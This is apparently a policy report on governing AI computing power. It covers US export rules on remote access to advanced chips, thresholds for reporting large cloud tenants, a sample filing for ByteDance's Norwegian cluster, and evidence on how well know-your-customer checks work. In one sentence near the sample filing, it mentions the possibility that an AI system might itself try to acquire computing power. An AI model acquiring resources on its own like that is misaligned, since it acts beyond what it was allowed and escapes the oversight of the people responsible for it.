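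BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, followed in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies, and would have controlled the export of some advanced models. After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, it formally withdrew the rule and abolished the approval scheme for data centres.

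Customer checks also appear in a rule on sales to China itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). It sets conditions for BIS to consider licences for certain chips, including that the Chinese recipient check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The operator does this checking for the benefit of a foreign government, and the host state, China, gets no report from it.

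### A threshold measured in chips

The most extensive rule so far concerns remote access. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, saying it was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips. BIS credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while BIS accepts comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

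Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS measures computing power here in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, summed over all the chips in question. A National Law Review (2026) article converts this into 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

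That threshold is low. An H100 cluster of that size would fit in 95 servers and draw about 1 MW with cooling, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 MW. Spring's cluster at Glomfjord was almost seven times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. However, it counted chips delivered, while the new rule counts chips a tenant can access.

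The threshold also depends on the chips a customer rents, whereas the one in the 2024 proposal depended on the size of a training run. An operator can check the number of chips against its own allocation records without knowing what the tenant computes. But TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would exceed the threshold, while one that rented 700 for three years would not. At 40% utilisation, the second company could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

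Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant across several buildings, because the rule also counts computing power at "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link sites, and large clouds routinely connect their regions, so the rule could cover much of a hyperscaler's business. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider whether to put customers from the embargoed countries on separate capacity.

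The rule also appears to add up the access of all covered companies at a site. If so, ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Operators would then need to know the parent companies of fairly small customers, which the proposals described earlier would not have covered.

### Which tenants count

The headquarters and ultimate-parent test would identify Spring as a Chinese customer because its parent is ByteDance. The rule also covers more than the company that signs the contract, since it applies to computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. A second National Law Review (2026) article interprets this to include access through an intermediary. The rule would therefore still cover Tencent, even though NowNaw reportedly sits between it and Datasection.

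BIS goes further in its explanation of the word "for". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from elsewhere that trains or helps to train a model for a company in an embargoed country, or provides models to such a company. This would cover the Dublin engineering firm in the earlier example if its client were a Chinese company. The operator would have to ask the firm about its business to find this out, because the client owns no part of the firm and so would not appear in its ownership records.

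Suppliers under the new rule are also expected to find out whether anyone in an embargoed country has direct or indirect ownership "or control" of a data centre's customers, whereas the suspended 50% rule counts only ownership. BIS says it wants to stop companies from escaping through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight think the new rule widens the meaning of "ultimate parent" beyond ownership. It could cover a Chinese shareholder with 49% of a tenant and the right to appoint its board. A lender such as Apex, which held a claim on Megaspeed's equipment, would be a harder case.

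Only one part of the rule depends on the workload. Suppliers need no licence if the computing power is used exclusively as a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks or suggests products or content but does not generate new content. This could matter to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommending videos. But a cluster that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night would not qualify. To tell these uses apart, the operator would have to rely on the tenant's declaration or on telemetry, with the limitations already described. Anyone who uses the exception must report the arrangement to BIS (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026).

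### How the supplier learns about the tenant

BIS relies on the companies that sell chips to data centres instead of asking the data centres for lists of their customers. Export law makes a supplier responsible for what it knows, and "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier must now obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS.

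Suppose a Norwegian operator orders 100 new servers. The manufacturer asks how the operator has checked its tenants, and whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls any of them. If the operator already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the manufacturer needs a licence. If the operator says it has no such tenants and can describe convincing checks, the manufacturer can ship.

If the operator refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knew of a prohibited use, unless the manufacturer can resolve the doubt before shipping. The presumption applies even if the operator has a good reason for not answering. For instance, its confidentiality agreements might forbid it to discuss its tenants, or a tenant might be a reseller that keeps its own customers secret. An operator that wants more chips thus has a strong incentive to renegotiate its contracts and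 question its resellers.

This makes the rule stronger than a reporting duty backed only by fines, because an operator that cannot get new chips will soon fall behind its competitors. It is weaker in that the manufacturer asks its questions at the time of sale, and tenants can change the following month. BIS relies on the operator to deal with such changes. American export law covers transfers of controlled goods within a foreign country, and BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as such a transfer, even if no chip moves. An operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after delivery therefore needs its own authorisation. WilmerHale notes that this applies to anyone in possession of the chips, including operators that had no part in importing them and foreign sites run by American companies.

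The tenant gives the information to the operator, the operator passes it to the supplier, and BIS receives it on request. The Norwegian government is not part of this chain. Even the supplier may learn little more than whether the operator has covered tenants, because the rule requires sufficient information about the checks but does not explicitly require the operator to name every customer.

The rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States either, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 proposal would have required the operator to identify the company. Without it, the United States, as a host state, has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

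### Tenants already in place

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. Nscale faces this deadline over ByteDance's use of sites in Norway and Iceland. BIS will decide on applications case by case, and operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

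WilmerHale point out two gaps in this provision. The rule does not define "significant", although BIS probably means the threshold of 12 million TPP. It also does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would exempt an operator from.

BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 rule, which requires a licence to export chips "for" a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a covered country. BIS now says the rule always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It says companies that broke the rule under this reading should report themselves.

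This casts doubt on the legality of some earlier rentals. If Tencent was the only customer in Osaka, as reported, those chips would have needed a licence from the start under BIS's reading. Datasection's chief executive says the Commerce Department approved their use, which would be a defence if he can document it. Whether a licence was needed at Glomfjord would depend on Spring's share of the site. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable, and the first National Law Review article treats them as a ban announced three years after the event.

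### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology. A tenant that rents computing power receives none of these, since it sends in a job and gets back the results while the chips stay where they are. BIS used to say the same in guidance quoted by WilmerHale, which held that providing computational capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider was not shipping or transmitting anything controlled to the user.

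BIS can reply that it is still controlling goods, because the chips are American products, the law allows it to restrict their export for particular uses, and serving a large Chinese tenant is one such use. This argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier needs a licence before the chips leave. It is weaker when a foreign operator imported its chips lawfully and later signs up a Chinese customer, because BIS then has to treat the new contract as a transfer of goods.

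BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill, which counts against the view that the 2018 law already covers such access. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

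A court could eventually settle the question, although the 2018 law exempts export controls from the statute companies usually use to challenge agency decisions. Few operators are likely to test the rule, because getting their next shipment of chips matters more to them than a ruling.

### Monthly reports on shipments

The November rule also contains a reporting duty that a host state might mistake for a duty to report who runs AI workloads. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exception. In the other five countries, recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier reports its shipments to BIS every month.

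According to the second National Law Review article, each report must identify the companies involved, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, along with the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date. This is better information about hardware than most host states get from customs entries, which may not give a chip's model or the importer's parent. But the reports cover deliveries, so if Microsoft receives 10,000 chips in Malaysia, the report will link them to Microsoft and ordinarily not to the customers who later rent them. The reports also go to Washington, so a host state would have to ask BIS to share the data.

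### Who receives the information?

The table compares the American rules with the nearest equivalents in host states.

| Rule | Information | Who collects it | Which government can get it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers, their owners and large training runs | Operators and resellers | United States | Apparently never finalised |
| US approval scheme for data centres, 2024 | Customers of approved sites | Operators | United States | Abolished in November 2026 |
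| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Whether tenants have owners or controllers in the covered countries | Operators, then chip suppliers | United States | In force |
| US monthly reports, 2026 | Shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries | Chip suppliers | United States | In force |
| China's real-name rules | Account holder's identity | Operators | China, as host | In force |
| India's cyber-security direction, 2022 | Customer's identity, ownership and stated purpose | Operators | India, as host | In force |
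| Malaysia's disclosure plan, 2026 | AI chips, electricity use and customers | Operators | Malaysia, as host | In preparation |

No host state is known to require cloud operators to report their tenants' AI workloads. Laws in the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia cover related matters.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering workloads. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the systemic-risk threshold. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also places safety duties on the developers of very large models. Neither law requires anything of the data centre, so the authorities depend on the developer to come forward. The EU duty also applies only to models offered in the EU, so a foreign company could train a model in Ireland and offer it only in Asia without having to notify the Commission.

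The EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify their traders so that a shopper can, for example, trace the seller of a dangerous toy. It doesn't extend this duty to companies that rent out servers.

Australia requires the owners of some important data centres to give the government details of their ownership and operations. Like the Dutch register and those planned in Britain and Singapore, this requirement covers information about the operator. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies largely on voluntary cooperation, so it would have given an official little help in finding out about Osaka.

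### Real names in China and India

China has required real names for many online services since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. In practice, to rent servers in mainland China, a customer has to prove its identity to the cloud company with an identity card or business licence. The company must also assist the police and security services, so the authorities can find out who is behind an account.

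China has another advantage over most host states because it does not let foreign companies run public clouds there directly. A Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates Azure in China, and Amazon's cloud also runs through Chinese partners. Domestic companies that must obey Chinese law therefore hold the customer records. But the real-name rules establish only who opened the account, and a shell company with a valid business licence can pass the check.

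India requires providers to collect more information. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, issued a direction to data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They must record each customer's verified name, address and contact details, as well as its ownership pattern, its purpose for renting, the rental period and the internet addresses assigned to it. They must keep these records for five years after the customer leaves.

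India wrote its direction to help investigate cyberattacks. Cloud operators must record who owns each customer and the customer's stated purpose, which gives a rough idea of the workload. They hand over these records when CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, asks for them, so the government isn't alerted when a new customer rents 5,000 chips. A customer running AI workloads could truthfully give its purpose as "software development", and operators don't have to record the number of chips or the amount of computing.

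Several VPN companies removed their servers from India in 2022 because the country's requirement to keep records of their users would have defeated the purpose of their service. This is poor evidence of how AI clouds would react, because they cannot move thousands of chips as easily and their customers do not usually pay for anonymity.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is moving towards a duty aimed specifically at AI chips. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor who operates data centres, where they are and how many AI chips they use, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Both Megaspeed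 and several of the large American cloud providers have used it as a base.

After the American rule came out a few days later, Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The ministry would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new disclosure requirements, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The requirements will also cover how much electricity a data centre uses and how many AI chips it imports. A separate bill on data centres should reach parliament in 2027.

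Malaysia's existing rules on AI chips dealt with chips leaving the country. Since July 2025, the ministry has placed extra requirements on the export and transit of powerful American chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A tenant in China can use chips in Johor without exporting any, so the ministry would not have learned about the tenant through those rules.

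If the plan becomes law, Malaysia could be the first host state to collect chip numbers and customer information together. With both, it could calculate the most computing a site's tenants could do. How much it would learn depends largely on details Johari has not given. A duty to list customers "in China" would miss Spring, a Singapore company, unless operators also had to report parent companies. A total number of chips per site would not show how many each customer had. He has announced nothing about what the chips are computing.

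Johari has also said that operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. This fits the immediate purpose of helping Malaysian companies comply with the US rule, but it lets the US government decide which chips Malaysia counts. If BIS stopped controlling an older chip, Malaysia would stop counting it, even though a large cluster of older chips can still train an AI model.

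Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, finds the ministry's lack of customer data understandable. Operators never had to disclose it before, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He adds that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the servers they house. Bridge Data Centres, for example, could have named Megaspeed as its customer, but the ministry would have had to ask Megaspeed about Alibaba.

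## What would a host's reporting duty have to contain?

Malaysia has not settled most of the details of its disclosure plan. Any host state that wants a reporting duty has to decide who files a customer report (a filing in which an operator tells a government about a customer or its computing use), which customers require one, what it contains, when it is due and who may read it. Nscale's cluster at Glomfjord is a useful test of these choices because the tenant, its parent company and the number of chips are now public.

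### Who files the report

The operator is the natural choice to report, because it assigns the chips and sends the bills. A building owner usually knows only which company leases the hall. A host could still require building owners to name that company, so that the regulator knows which operators to expect reports from.

The law should also require the company that runs the chips to report what anyone in its group knows about the customer. According to Dina, the loan agreement for the Glomfjord chips refers to a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. Cloud groups often sign customers through one company and run the data centre through another. If the company running the data centre had to report only its own customers, it could truthfully say that its sole customer was another part of its group.

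An operator that trains its own models has no outside customer to report. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classifying its computing as internal or by not naming itself as a customer. Such a company would report on itself.

A reporting duty is harder to apply to resellers. The American proposal of 2024 would have required foreign resellers to report large training runs through their American suppliers. Since resellers prefer to keep their customer lists from their suppliers, a host could instead let them report directly to the regulator. For example, the operator would report that a reseller holds 1,000 chips, the reseller would report who is using them, and both would quote the same contract number. If the reseller's customers accounted for only 700 chips, the regulator could ask about the other 300.

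The duty also needs a limit, or it would cover everyone who uses a chatbot. Heim and colleagues exclude services that give customers access to a ready-made model. Under that approach, a report would include a company that rents chips to run a chatbot, but not the chatbot's users.

### What should trigger a report?

Many existing registration rules depend on a site's size, which is a poor guide to the size of its largest tenant. Nscale's flagship site in Norway had only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. The article does not name Glomfjord, but the planned capacity matches Glomfjord's. If the site is Glomfjord, a law covering data centres with at least 10 MW in operation would have exempted it, even though Spring's servers could have drawn about 4 MW, nearly two-thirds of what was running.

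Malaysia plans to collect data on chip imports and power use, which also describe a site rather than a tenant. To find large tenants, a host could trigger the reporting duty based on the capacity a customer rents, the computing it uses or the purpose it declares.

**Capacity.** The American remote-access rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, and a host could apply the same threshold to each customer. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 36,000 (2,250 × 16). Spring's 2,304 chips have a total TPP of about 83 million, about seven times the threshold. Under this rule, Nscale would have had to report Spring as soon as it handed over the 334th chip, regardless of how Spring used the chips.

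However, TPP does not account for memory. The threshold is about 750 chips for both the H100 and the H200, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two chips have the same peak speed, but the H200 has considerably more memory and can often serve a large model to more users at once. A TPP threshold therefore treats two clusters as equal even if one is much better at inference.

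**Computing used.** Egan and Heim prefer a threshold based on the total number of operations. They point out that operators already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into operations. For Glomfjord over 90 days, the formula gives:

*2,304 chips × 2,250 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

At this rate, Spring would have reached a trigger of 10^25 FLOP after about 56 days and a trigger of 10^26 after about 18 months. Even if the whole cluster had started work on 12 June 2025, the day Nscale first signed the loan for the chips, it would not have reached 10^26 FLOP until late December 2026, three months after the Financial Times named ByteDance.

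These figures describe what the cluster could have done, and are not evidence that ByteDance trained any model there.

The date also depends on the assumed utilisation. Spring would have reached 10^25 FLOP in 46 days at 49%, the figure implied by the European Commission's example, or in 66 days at the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume. The number format also affects the date, because a B200 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

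A law could avoid these arguments by counting rented capacity instead of estimating the work done. At 40% utilisation, performing 10^25 FLOP requires enough capacity for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or about 3.1 million hours on a B200. The law would fix the speed for each type of chip, and the operator could then calculate the total from its invoices.

The duty would also have to specify the period over which computation is counted. A customer with exactly 12 million TPP could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the count reset every January, that customer could stay below both the capacity threshold and a 10^25 FLOP threshold indefinitely, even though it would reach 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP over two years.

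A host that worries only about large training runs could require a report when a customer declares that it is planning one. This would produce few reports, and they could arrive before the run began. At Glomfjord, the duty to report would have depended on Spring's answer, and Nscale would have had nothing to report if Spring had said it was recommending videos to TikTok users.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the American rule exempts commercial recommender systems because they do not pose the same national security threat as the models it is meant to restrict. A host might disagree with this exemption, especially if it also wants the reports to plan its electricity supply.

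| Trigger | When would Nscale have had to report Spring? | What the operator needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW in operation at the site | Probably not at all, on the 6.4 MW figure | The site's power draw | Misses large tenants at small sites |
| 12 million TPP per customer | When it handed over the 334th chip | Its allocation records | Misses smaller clusters that run for years |
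| 10^25 FLOP per customer | After about 56 days | Chip-hours and an agreed conversion | The run may be over by then |
| 10^26 FLOP per customer | After about 18 months | The same | Even later |
| Declared training of a large model | Unknown | The customer's plans | Depends on the customer's answer |

A combination would work better than any one of these. The host could require the operator to report a customer that rents more than 12 million TPP for over a week, or whose total use since the start of its first contract exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The one-week minimum would exempt short tests, and the cumulative total would eventually cover a small cluster that runs for years. A customer would need about 42,000 H100s to perform 10^25 FLOP within the exempt week, and the operator would then have to report it under the second condition. Purpose would be a question on the form rather than a condition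 for reporting, so a customer could not avoid the report by giving a particular answer.

### Adding up accounts, affiliates and sites

A threshold applied to each account separately would be easy to avoid. Nscale could have divided Spring's 2,304 chips among seven accounts with no more than 330 chips each. Each account would have stayed just below 12 million TPP, so Nscale would have had nothing to report. The seven accounts could all have been Spring's, or ByteDance could have used seven subsidiaries. The operator therefore has to combine the totals for all accounts with the same ultimate parent. For the total number of operations, it must also include accounts that have since closed.

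To do this, it must recognise a company that appears under different names. In press coverage of Nscale, Spring's name appears both with and without full stops after "Pte" and "Ltd", so a simple text search for one form would miss the other. Company registration numbers avoid this problem. Banks also use a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, to recognise the same firm across borders.

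The total also has to cover every site a tenant uses, since some use several, as ByteDance does with Nscale in Norway and Iceland. If a company rented 300 B200s in each country, each site would provide 10.8 million TPP and neither host would receive a report, although the company would have 21.6 million TPP. An operator that runs both sites has the records to add them up.

The American rule combines only linked data centres, which makes sense for estimating the largest possible training run, since unlinked chips cannot work on the same job. But a host may also want to know how much capacity a foreign company controls in total, whether or not its sites are linked. The report could give the total for all sites and state which ones are linked.

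Each operator sees only its own bills, so none can add up a customer's use across several operators. If a company rented 300 B200s from each of five operators, it would have 54 million TPP in total, but each operator could correctly conclude that it had nothing to report. Egan and Heim want operators to compare records, and they recommend that the US government publish guidance on what operators may share without breaking competition law. Competitors could also use shared customer lists to divide up the market.

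A regulator is better placed to do the sum, since operators would not have to show one another anything. But if the duty began at 12 million TPP, the regulator would receive no reports from the five operators and have nothing to add up. The law would need a second, lower threshold at which operators would send a short notice with the customer's registration number, ultimate parent and TPP. If that threshold were 1.2 million TPP, or about 33 B200s, a customer would have to use more than ten operators to exceed 12 million without appearing in a notice. When the notices for one parent added up to more than 12 million, the regulator would ask each operator for a full report.

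The drawback of the lower threshold is that it would cover firms that rent only five servers. Its benefit depends on what the host is looking for. Developers prefer to train large models on one tightly connected cluster, so few would split a training run across five operators. Inference is much easier to split, since copies of the same model can answer questions independently. A host that cared only about large training runs could reasonably do without the short notices.

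Even then, a national regulator would see only the chips on its own territory and any foreign sites its operators reported. If ByteDance rented from Nscale in Norway and from a different operator in Iceland, the two governments would have to compare reports to find the total.

### A sample filing

The table shows what a report on Glomfjord might have looked like, filled in from press coverage. Nscale could have completed most of the missing entries from its own records.

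| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator and site | The Nscale company that runs the chips; Glomfjord, Norway |
| Customer on the contract | Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, Singapore, with its registration number |
| Ultimate parent | ByteDance, headquartered in China |
| How the operator established this | Third-party check of both companies; date not public |
| Resellers or clients the customer is acting for | Not public |
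| Chips | 2,304 Nvidia B200s, about 83 million TPP |
| Start and end of the rental | Not public |
| Chip-hours used so far | Not public; at most about 5 million every 90 days |
| Type of workload | Not public; the choices would be training, inference, both, other or unknown |
| Basis for the workload entry | Customer's declaration, telemetry or both |
| The group's other capacity with this operator | Nscale sites in Iceland; number of chips not public |

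The parent company needs its own field because a contract may not name it. Dina reports that the loan agreement names Spring but not ByteDance, although the bank knew about the connection. If Nscale had copied the customer's details from that agreement, the Norwegian government would have received the name of an obscure company in Singapore, but not the name of its parent.

A January 2026 US rule already asks about both (Federal Register, 2026). Companies that apply to sell certain chips to China must list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Spring would appear on such a list only because of its parent. But a host should not copy the eight places. Israel is not among them, so a Dutch rule with the same list would have told the government nothing about the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure. A host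 that wants to know who uses its data centres has to ask about every large tenant, including American and domestic ones.

The field for clients is for cases like the Dublin engineering firm that trains a model for a foreign defence ministry. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI system might itself try to acquire computing power. They want measures to ensure that a legitimate legal entity is behind every account, and the registration number would serve that purpose too.

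The workload field needs an "unknown" option, because an operator that rents out bare metal may have no readings from the chips and only the customer's word for what they are running. If the form forced it to choose a workload, it would have to guess. The field for the basis of the answer lets an official who reads "inference" see whether it came from a customer's declaration or a month of network measurements, which are very different kinds of evidence.

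The form has no fields for the model's name, code, training data or number of users. An operator could not verify the training data, for instance, without looking at them, so a host that wants such details should ask the developer.

### When is it due?

An annual report, like the one on energy use in the EU, would be far too slow, and so would a quarterly report on its own. If reports were due 30 days after each quarter ended, a customer could start a 90-day training run on the first day of a quarter and finish it a month before the regulator read about it.

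But customers usually reserve large clusters well in advance, so a host could ask for a first report when the customer signs and a confirmation when the chips start running. It would need both, because data centres are often late. According to the Business Times article, Nscale's Norwegian site was six months behind schedule, so a government that relied only on the first report might have believed for half a year that a tenant was already there.

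After that, quarterly updates could give the chip-hours. Operators should report some changes sooner, such as a new ultimate parent, a new reseller or a switch from inference to training. The American proposal of 2024 allowed operators 15 days to report a large training run, and a similar period would suit these changes. Megaspeed's ownership changed twice in one year, so an annual check could have missed one of its owners.

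### The clause in Nscale's loan

Nscale had already agreed to report on Spring to its lender, Macquarie. Because of Spring's connection to ByteDance, Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware, which drew on Financial Times reporting. Nscale signed a restated version of the loan agreement on 22 September 2025.

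This is a helpful precedent for a host state. An operator agreed to monitor a tenant that provided almost three-quarters of its revenue, and to tell an outsider if something looked wrong. It did so for a $105 million loan, which is small for the industry. This agreement makes it harder for operators to argue that such monitoring is impossible or that no business could afford it. It is unclear from the press accounts what Nscale measured, whether Spring had agreed to the monitoring, or whether Nscale ever reported anything.

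The clause would be a poor substitute for regular reports, though. Macquarie already knew who the tenant was and how many chips it had, so it needed to hear only about anomalies. A government that received only those reports would not know about a tenant that behaved normally. If the contract allowed Spring to train large models, a large training run would not have been an anomaly.

A host could add a similar clause to its own law, but would have to be more precise. The word "suspicious" makes sense in the loan because the lender was worried about one set of rules. A law could instead list the events an operator must report, such as a cluster that appears to be training although the customer declared inference, a tenant that connects its chips to another tenant's cluster, or a customer that refuses to say whether it is reselling. Without such a list, operators might report every odd reading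 to protect themselves, as banks sometimes do with unusual payments.

### What would the report give away?

Customers have a reasonable objection to a reporting duty: they rent chips under confidentiality agreements, and many would not want any government to know how they use them. A company might also fear that officials who receive the report will want to see its data next.

Heim and colleagues reply that none of this requires reading customer data. The contract and the bill show who the customer is and how much compute they used, and a declaration or telemetry can show the type of workload.

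Egan and Heim overstate their case when they write that their approach requires no privacy trade-offs, on the grounds that the operator already knows how much computing each customer uses. A customer who gives an operator information for billing has not agreed to share it with a government, and a report can be sensitive even if it contains no customer data.

Competitors could learn a lot from these reports. A rival that saw one on Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia would know when the chips were due to start running and could estimate the largest model Tencent might train there. Competitors might also work out prices. Spring paid Nscale $24 million in 2025, so anyone who knew how many chip-hours Spring used that year could calculate the price per chip-hour and offer ByteDance a slightly better deal.

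Other governments would also be interested in the reports. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chip exports to them. A host that kept a file on each large Chinese tenant could show that it was watching for evasion, but it would also come under pressure to hand the files over. A Chinese company would have to assume that the US government might read any report its operator filed in Norway or Malaysia. Foreign defence ministries would have similar worries about the host itself, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American operators to sell to foreign governments.

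The host can reduce these risks by collecting less data. Monthly chip-hours are enough to calculate the total, whereas hourly figures could reveal when a developer started and stopped each experiment. The operator can report its conclusion about the workload without sharing the telemetry behind it. The report doesn't need to include login records or engineers' names.

There are many precedents for making private companies keep records for the state, and Heim and colleagues mention airlines, banks and telephone companies. But the EU's highest court struck down the EU directive on telephone and internet records in 2014, partly because it covered practically everyone. A duty that applied to a few hundred large corporate tenants would be easier to defend than one that covered everybody with a cloud account, which is another reason to be cautious about the lower threshold for short notices.

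The law should also limit who can read the reports. One office could receive them, and other agencies would have to give a legal reason for each request. Barring the ministries that promote domestic AI companies would be sensible, because those ministries might pass on what they learned about foreign rivals. The law would need separate conditions for sharing reports with other governments, since Norway and Iceland could not otherwise combine their figures. The public could see national totals, as it does for the EU's energy reports, as long as no single tenant made up most of a total.

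Parliament is a harder case. If the reports were completely secret, a minister in Karremans's position would know the answer to a question like Teunissen's but could not give it to parliament. The law could let the minister brief a committee in private.

Finally, the host has to decide how long to keep the reports. A model can cause harm long after its developer has trained it and left the data centre, and an investigator would then need the old report to find out who had rented the chips. Deleting reports after a year would reduce the damage from a leak, but India's rule that operators keep customer records for five years after the customer leaves is closer to what the investigator would need.

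## Would the reports be accurate, and could anyone check them?

The sample filing for Glomfjord looks reliable because a bank and a newspaper had already established its main facts. For most tenants, a regulator would have only the operator's account, which would often repeat what the tenant had told the operator. Banks and firms that set up companies have worked under similar rules for decades, so their record is the best available test of KYC. Researchers who have tested KYC in finance found it much less successful than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) implies when it calls KYC for AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance".

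### Asking for an anonymous company

International standards against money laundering require firms that set up and sell companies to establish who their customer really is. In 2010 and 2011 the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested these firms by sending 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 of them in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

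The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, compare the two rounds (the percentages do not add up to exactly 100):

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted an authenticated copy of an identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
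| Wanted a copy, but not an authenticated one | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of replies offered a company without requiring any identification. A customer had to write to about 11 firms on average to get such an offer. In the second round, the average was about 10, although many countries had tightened their ownership rules in between. This small change may mean nothing because the two rounds used different lists of firms, but there is no sign of improvement.

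Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, and *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern. In the first round, more than 40% of American replies offered an untraceable company. A host state therefore should not assume that an operator from a wealthy country checks its customers well. Strict laws helped somewhat. Findley and colleagues call the link between a country's rules and its firms' behaviour relatively strong, but by their figure the rules account for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

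*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the invented customer offered to pay a premium, or when the email suggested a risk of corruption.

For *Banking bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the three researchers then set up real shell companies and asked banks around the world for accounts. Some companies looked like vehicles for corruption or terrorist financing, while others looked harmless. The rules require banks to look harder at risky customers, but the banks treated both kinds almost alike. One explanation the researchers consider is that banks follow the same routine for every customer. A cloud operator's compliance staff could likewise file a tenant's certificate of incorporation without asking who was paying for the chips.

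Both experiments measured answers to emails. Some firms that asked for no documents at first might have asked for them before completing the sale.

### What happens to the reports

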